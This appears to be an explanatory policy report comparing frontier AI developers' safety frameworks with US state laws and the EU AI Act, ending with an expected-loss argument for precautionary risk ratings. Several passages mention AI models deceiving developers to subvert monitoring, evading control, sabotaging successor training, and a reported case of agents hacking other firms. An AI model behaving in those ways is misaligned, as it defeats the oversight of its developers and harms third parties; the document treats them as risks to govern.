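# Why AI developers rate their own systems riskier than the law requires

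## What does the law require, and what is left to the developer?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. These models can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into critical infrastructure. Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, therefore publish their own rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what they will do about it. The European Union has since passed legislation on these risks, followed by California, New York and Illinois. The companies' rules are stricter than any of these laws on some points, but the laws are stricter on others.

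Such a set of company rules is generally called a safety framework. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. In most frameworks, the developer describes in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous, known as a capability threshold. It then tests new models for that ability and promises extra protection once a model has it. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021.

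The extra safeguards are training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, restricting access, and protecting the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's other safeguards, so frameworks usually require stronger security against theft when a model has a dangerous ability.

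### How the frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. These commitments are voluntary, and each company still writes its own framework.

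By December 2025 twelve companies had published a safety framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many include each element. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, internal or external accountability, and a procedure for updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not). Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to testing that tries to draw out everything a model can do, and less thorough testing can make a model look safer than it is.

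Such a count shows whether an element is present but little about its strength. METR lists xAI among the nine with thresholds, yet xAI's document describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". OpenAI says more firmly that it does not release a model that has reached a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. The frameworks also cover different risks. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half cover the automation of AI research. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and models that work against their developers' intentions.

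The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, concluded that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to write parts of it into law. California was the first in the United States to do so.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models and created new liability for harm.

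The statute defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have lighter duties, mainly to produce a basic report on each new model and to report incidents.

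The number of models above the line is uncertain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine governance schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number above the line is probably higher. None of the three is an Anthropic model, yet Anthropic must register under New York's law, which uses the same line, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

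The duties of a covered company centre on what the statute calls catastrophic risk, and that definition is narrower than the everyday phrase. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of the model, must materially contribute to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done one of the following:

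- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not cover two separate attacks that each injure 30 people, or a crash in a company's share price, because lost equity value does not count as damage. It also excludes the risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

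A large frontier developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework", the legally required counterpart to the voluntary safety framework. (Some companies meet this duty with a separate document, called a compliance framework, and keep their voluntary one as well.) The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds, the safeguards it applies in response to test results, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, so even language that looks voluntary is legally binding.

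The company publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months by default.

The law sets a high bar for reporting incidents. Developers must report theft of model weights or loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that earlier drafts had set a lower bar, and that the change spares companies work but leaves governments with less information.

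The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the statute, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for companies' disclosures. A company has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk. The committee also listed provisions that had been removed from the bill, including a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

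### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has had two versions, and descriptions of the first still circulate. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the operative part of the first version. It also moves the effective date to January 1, 2027, so the act is not yet in force.

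New York's new text closely follows California's SB 53. The computing and revenue cutoffs and the definition of catastrophic risk are the same, and the clause on thresholds is identical. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter, while California's text says only "describes".

The larger differences are in administration. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file there. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and contains no judgement about any model. The office opened registration in November 2026, and within days the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to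 Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements by regulation. New York therefore has a way to raise its legal minimum (the least a developer must do on a given point to comply) without a new statute, whereas California's legislature kept that kind of power for itself.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Dunne (2026) describes it as the third law in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set with shared scope and definitions. Illinois also requires an independent third party to audit the developer's safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction does. Congress has passed no counterpart to these state laws, and the federal government has so far acted through voluntary testing agreements and a June 2026 export control order.

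### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, covers more models and more kinds of harm. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, with no revenue test. The European Commission's AI Office can extend these duties to a smaller model if it considers the risk great enough. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

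The act gives few details on how to do any of this. Those are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign and use to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the act, but has to show this some other way.

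METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, treats a risk as systemic if a developer could reasonably foresee large-scale harm from it to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no numerical threshold for deaths or financial damage. The company always examines four such risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. It then looks for other systemic risks that its model might pose.

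The company defines tiers for each risk. The Code requires these tiers to be based on the model's capabilities, to be measurable, and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. METR gives an example for cyber offence, in which a model reaches the tier when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR chose the eight-hour figure itself. The Code does not prescribe any tiers, so another company could choose four hours or forty.

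In the last step, the company decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It compares its test results with the tiers, accounts for how well its safeguards work, and adds a margin for uncertainty. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess again before going ahead. Signatories must therefore give the regulator a reasoned decision about each risk, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. But the company still sets both the tiers and the criteria for acceptance.

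Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now demand information, seek access to a model for its own evaluations, require measures to reduce a risk, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines. The Commission says it will try technical dialogue with companies first and use the new powers if dialogue falls short.

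The AI Office has only begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and noted that lawyers dispute whether the act covers such cases. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The office's capacity is also limited. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

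The four laws also differ on several duties that have little to do with thresholds:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
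| Outside evaluation | Optional; the developer discloses its extent | Optional; the developer discloses its extent | Independent audit required | Required by the Code, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Yes, mainly through a separate EU directive |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code's rule on outside evaluation has broad exceptions. A company does not need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find suitable experts.

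### Who rates the model

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they go about "defining and assessing thresholds", the RAISE Act repeats the phrase, and the Code has signatories define their own tiers. None of these laws sets a threshold for each dangerous ability or requires an official to declare that a model has crossed one. The nearest thing to an official rating is the European class of models with systemic risk. A model normally enters that class because of the computing power used to train it, before anyone has shown that it can do anything dangerous.

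Legislators had a reason to leave thresholds to developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A threshold fixed by statute in 2024 would have reflected that year's worries and tests. The objection is that developers give the ratings and have the most to lose from a high one. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". He was arguing for outside evaluators, who check a developer's work against the developer's own threshold but do not decide where that threshold should be.

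A developer could therefore publish a very lenient threshold for biological weapons in California, and the leniency alone would break no rule as long as its statements about the risk were honest. In Europe, the developer would be more likely to be corrected, because the AI Office can test the model and require further measures. It is unknown how far the office would press a disagreement over a threshold, because it has not yet brought such a case in public.

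There is no official rating to compare against, so the claim that a company is "stricter than the law" can mean more than one thing. It can refer to the size of the harm. A company that acts on the prospect of ten deaths is stricter than SB 53, which sets the threshold at 51. It can also refer to the risks covered, in which case the answer depends on the jurisdiction. A framework limited to weapons and cyberattacks leaves out manipulation, which the Code covers but the American statutes do not.

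Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Treating a model as over the threshold because tests cannot rule it out is a precautionary rating, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. Safeguards can differ even when two parties agree on the danger. Both statutes require a developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights but set no level of security, whereas a company's own framework can commit it to stopping a particular class of attacker.

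A developer's own framework can impose duties earlier than the law does, but the statutes set the deadlines for reporting incidents. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it, while California requires a public report on a model only when it is released. The Seoul commitments contain no deadline for reporting incidents, but from January a developer in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has reason to believe one has occurred.

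## Where are developers' own thresholds stricter than the law, and where are they looser?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary safety framework for dangerous models and a compliance framework written for regulators. Most of the rules that go beyond the law are in the voluntary frameworks, which also leave out some harms that the law covers. The current voluntary frameworks are version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The compliance frameworks are OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework.

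The two voluntary frameworks compare with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice as follows:

| | SB 53 | EU Code | OpenAI (voluntary) | Anthropic (voluntary) | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Large-scale harm, no figure | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | The laws |
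| Manipulation | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | EU Code |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Covered | Under research, no threshold | No threshold | The laws |
| Cyberattacks | Covered, company writes the threshold | Covered, company writes the tiers | Two thresholds | No threshold | OpenAI |
| Automated AI research | Not listed | Not among the four named risks | Two thresholds | One threshold | The developers |
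| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations | Any with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | All public models, some internal ones | The developers |
| Halt to development | None | If the company finds the risk unacceptable | At the Critical level | Only in certain competitive situations | OpenAI |
| Security of model weights | Company describes it | Adequate protection | A list of required controls | At least its present controls | The developers |

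### How much harm counts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher bar for harm than California's SB 53. It defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even on the lowest reading of those words (two thousand people and $200 billion), the casualty threshold is about forty times SB 53's, and the money threshold is two hundred times.

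Anthropic gives no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term for the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It says in a footnote that it means the term in its plain sense and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents.

The definitions also count different kinds of loss. A cyberattack that shut down a country's payment systems for weeks could cost hundreds of billions of dollars in lost business while destroying very little property. OpenAI's definition covers such a loss, but California's probably doesn't. California's definition is clearly stricter for deaths and injuries.

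OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This is a reasonable way for a company to decide where its best evaluators should work, but a chemical attack that killed 300 people would far exceed California's threshold and still fall well below OpenAI's.

OpenAI's compliance document mostly closes this gap by including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, but this difference probably has little effect, since OpenAI gives its figures as one example of severe harm and says separately that the document covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

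A high bar for harm does not necessarily delay a company's response. OpenAI's definition of harm determines which risks it tracks, but the company must add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat, so OpenAI can apply the threshold without having to estimate how many people the novice would kill. SB 53 sets a precise and lower casualty figure, which widens the range of risks a company must write about, but the law prescribes no response.

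### Which risks count

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm;
- OpenAI can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition;
- the harm is new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

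Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is not among them. OpenAI argues that many of the problems with persuasive AI need society-wide solutions, and it deals with them by prohibiting political manipulation and investigating influence operations.

The EU Code requires signatories to examine harmful manipulation, so OpenAI, which has signed, includes it in the Frontier Governance Framework, but the section on manipulation contains no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. The practical effect of the Code's stricter rule will depend on whether the European Commission's AI Office accepts that argument.

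The Code also requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it names. But when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' voluntary frameworks, most came close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. These frameworks work from fixed lists of risks, typically weapons and cyberattacks.

Some developers' thresholds also omit nuclear and radiological weapons, which SB 53 lists alongside chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI moved them out of its tracked categories in 2025, saying that the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, the materials are hard to get, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse help with such weapons, but no nuclear capability automatically triggers further safeguards. Anthropic's voluntary thresholds cover only chemical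 and biological weapons.

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold either, although SB 53 and the Code both cover cyberattacks. The omission is surprising because the company treats the risk as serious elsewhere. Anthropic says that its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, uses tiers to assess cyber offence, all four kinds of unconventional weapon, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Its proposal for legislation (Anthropic, 2026) lists offensive cyber operations among four risks for which the law should require tests.

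OpenAI and Anthropic go further than the law on the automation of AI research. SB 53 covers a model that evades its developer's control, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention a model that speeds up the development of other models. Both companies treat such a speed-up as dangerous in itself, because new abilities could arrive faster than anyone could test them or build protections.

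### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each tracked category. A capability is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

In biology and chemistry, the High threshold concerns novices and known threats. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. A model also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can engineer or synthesise a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

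A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model is Critical only if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

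OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement measure a model's effect on research. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. For example, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

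OpenAI attaches requirements to these levels that SB 53 does not prescribe. It must have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

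OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concluded on August 7 that Astra, a model still under development, might reach the upper level, Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI then required the strictest isolation for work involving Astra and monitored every internal use of the model with tools. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, OpenAI's first at that level.

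OpenAI's thresholds are more specific than anything in the statutes, but they still depend on judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help or a "reasonably hardened" target. OpenAI runs automated tests first. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. The study of providers' frameworks found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because the frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

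OpenAI's compliance document has three tiers for weapons. The second and third use the High and Critical definitions for biology and chemistry from its voluntary Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and the top cyber tier also copies the framework's wording closely. For loss of control, OpenAI adds tiers that the framework lacks. These are based on how independently a model can work and how well it can evade monitoring, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory.

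The compliance document is looser about what happens once a model reaches a tier. It contains no automatic halt to development at the third tier. Instead, OpenAI weighs the risk that remains after safeguards and does not release the model if that risk is too high. The document also omits an estimate of when the company's models may reach higher tiers, which METR includes in its template for the EU Code. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary for EU purposes, so the full version may include this estimate.

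### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic lists its thresholds in a table with two columns of responses. One column gives the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. The other gives recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The recommendations are often much stricter, so anyone comparing Anthropic's rules with the law has to check which column each rule comes from.

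Anthropic's first threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This is close to OpenAI's High threshold, but OpenAI's wording covers only creating the threat, not using the weapon. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous content), vetted access for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

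The second threshold covers new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can replace scarce expertise. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities. With the model, the team could design and use a weapon that would otherwise have required one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. The company plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to share the most worrying scenarios with policymakers. It recommends considerably stronger security for the industry, roughly level 4 of the five-level scale devised by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, but does not promise to reach that level itself at this threshold. Level 4 is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers.

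The third threshold concerns sabotage by AI systems. A model reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least moderate ability to act independently and deceptively. It must also be plausible that its sabotage could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will first apply inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's firm commitment for this threshold is to report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk. SB 53 creates similar duties.

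The fourth is the automation of research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider it met if the overall rate of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. In July 2026, the company clarified that a steady or slowing overall rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Automation could therefore contribute a great deal to research without meeting the second condition if other factors were slowing progress.

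At this fourth threshold, Anthropic's own plans become more demanding. They include unusually ambitious security research, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. If Anthropic redacts its public risk report so heavily that an outside researcher could not judge the risk, it must also give an independent reviewer a much fuller version and let the reviewer publish an opinion.

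The law can be stricter than developers' own rules about outside checks on less capable models. Illinois will require an audit of a developer's safety practices whether or not a model has reached one of the developer's own thresholds. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

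Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a general duty to stop when safeguards were inadequate, but the current version does not, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's commitment to halt at the Critical level is therefore firmer as written.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind (2025) said the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework sharpened the definitions of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance and safeguards. To avoid leaving models just below a threshold unprotected, the company says it applies some safety and security measures earlier, as part of ordinary development. In April 2026, it added a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains.

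The early measures go beyond SB 53, which does not prescribe safeguards at any level of ability. Google DeepMind is also closer to the EU Code than its two rivals. Its voluntary framework covers harmful manipulation, and its risk assessments include an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable.

### Security and the choice of models

SB 53 lets a company meet its duty on unreleased weights by describing how it protects them, and the EU requires adequate cybersecurity. OpenAI lists the controls it requires for High models. For example, employees must use multi-factor authentication and managed devices, and more than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. Staff must also be on call around the clock to respond to incidents, and outside auditors must regularly check the controls.

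In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security must stop from stealing a model, excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders under pressure from a state. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from someone finding a way around the safeguards than from theft. The change loosened Anthropic's standard, which was still more specific than California's.

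Developers also cover models that the laws miss. OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. This can include an agent used only inside the company, an older model whose weights OpenAI decides to release, or a small model that is unexpectedly capable. OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before, which weakens the link between computing power and danger. A legal cutoff has the advantage of letting a company know in advance whether a model is covered, whereas OpenAI's rule leaves the company to decide what is plausible.

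Anthropic does not use a computing cutoff either. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report on all its public models and any internal models it considers significantly riskier than those it has already analysed. An internal model can qualify because it might act against Anthropic's intentions or because it can automate research. If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model qualifies, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. California law guarantees officials more frequent reports, because it requires summaries of internal risks every quarter. Those summaries are confidential, so Anthropic's policy gives the public more information.

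### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model can plan and carry out a complete cyberattack on a moderately defended company network without human help, but cannot reliably break into hardened systems.

SB 53 applies because the model is above the computing cutoff. The developer has to assess whether the model poses a catastrophic risk. It might pose one, because an automated attack on a hospital network could seriously injure more than 50 people. If a human hacker directed every step, the same attack would probably fall outside the statute's cyber category, which covers models acting without meaningful human oversight. The developer must publish a summary of its assessment when it releases the model and follow its own published framework. If the framework commits it only to monitoring users, monitoring is enough. New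 York's RAISE Act will require much the same.

A developer that has signed the EU Code must also judge the model against its own cyber tiers and add protection if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. The AI Office can question the decision.

If OpenAI were the developer, the model would be rated High under the Preparedness Framework because it automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI would have to apply its High security controls, build safeguards against misuse before release, and protect against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The Safety Advisory Group would review separate reports on the model's abilities and the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership would make the final decision. The model would not be rated Critical, so development could continue. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the model would probably be in Tier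 2. OpenAI would have to document why the remaining risk was acceptable, but that framework attaches no fixed set of safeguards to the tier.

If the developer were Anthropic, the model's cyber ability would not meet any of the four voluntary thresholds, though the model could meet the one on sabotage if Anthropic relied on it heavily and gave it extensive access. Anthropic would also have to assess the cyber risk under its compliance framework. It would probably restrict the model anyway. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, and that security professionals can apply for less restricted access at three levels. These restrictions are stricter than anything SB 53 prescribes, but no cyber threshold in the voluntary policy requires them.

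Google DeepMind would compare the model with its Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks and apply some protections even if the model fell short of that level.

If the developer had trained a model with the same abilities using only 5 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not cover it. The EU's rules still would, because their cutoff is lower. The model would still be High under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which would require the same safeguards before release.

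## Why would a developer rate a model as dangerous before it has proof?

Unlike the developer in the example above, real developers don't know exactly what their models can do. They have to rely on tests, which are better at showing that a model falls short of a capability threshold than at showing that it has crossed one. When a developer can no longer show that a model falls short, it may give the model a precautionary rating and treat it as if it had crossed the threshold. This makes the developer stricter than SB 53 and the RAISE Act about the burden of proof, even if its definition of harm is looser than theirs.

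### How passing tests leads to a high rating

OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a novice could make a known biological threat with the model's help. Nobody can test that directly, because novices would have to make weapons, so OpenAI tests the model for skills that a novice would lack. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public report on the model's tests and safeguards, the company assumes that laboratory work is one of the main obstacles, especially troubleshooting and the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. For example, OpenAI asks the model why an experiment went wrong and compares its answers with those of PhD scientists.

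A model that does badly on such questions probably can't guide a beginner through the whole process, so a low score is usually enough to rule out that danger. A high score is much weaker evidence that the danger exists, because the beginner still has to ask the right questions, recognise bad advice and carry out the procedure by hand. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says of these tests that "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

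Early models fail the tests for dangerous capabilities, so the developer can rule the danger out. Later models pass one test after another, until the developer can no longer show that a model is below the threshold but still has no proof that it is above. A trial in a real laboratory would give better evidence, but it takes months, and by then the company may have released another model.

The rating then depends on how the company's rule treats missing evidence. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its policy at the time required stronger protection if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI says that, as part of its safety margin, it has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

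OpenAI's scoring also makes a high rating more likely. When a model refuses to answer a question about dangerous biology, OpenAI counts the refusal as a correct answer, because it could hide an ability. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly. Counting refusals as correct raised its score to 90%, above OpenAI's cutoff of 80%.

### When a high rating pays

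Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the loss without safeguards is 100 units. The safeguards themselves cause a loss of 5 units, through computing, staff time and legitimate work that they wrongly block. Assume for now that they prevent the full loss of 100.

Releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Releasing it with safeguards has a loss of 5, so the high rating is the better choice. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected loss without safeguards is 100*p*, so the high rating stops being the better choice when *p* falls below 5%.

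| Chance that the model has crossed | Expected loss without safeguards | Cost with safeguards | Cheaper choice | False alarms per 100 high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5 | No safeguards | 99 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | Equal | 95 |
| 20% | 20 | 5 | Safeguards | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | Safeguards | 50 |

Suppose a developer gives a high rating to 100 models, each with a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold. It should expect 80 of those ratings to be wrong. It spends 400 units on safeguards for the 80 models that did not need them and 100 on safeguards for the other 20, which avoid losses of 2,000. The rule is therefore worth following even though most of its high ratings are false alarms. If a model is later found to be harmless, that does not show that the company was wrong to rate it high at the time.

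Imperfect safeguards weaken the case for a high rating but don't overturn it. If they prevent only half the loss, the model must be twice as likely to be dangerous to justify the rating, so the break-even probability rises to 10%. At a probability of 20%, the developer spends 5 on safeguards and still faces an expected loss of 10, for a total of 15, compared with an expected loss of 20 without them.

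The real figures are unknown, but the conclusion depends mainly on the ratio of the loss to the cost of the safeguards. If the loss is a thousand times that cost, a high rating is worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. A developer that required complete certainty of safety would rate every model as dangerous, so "cannot rule out" has to mean that the probability is above some level. OpenAI's compliance document gives no such level and describes a holistic judgement based on all the evidence.

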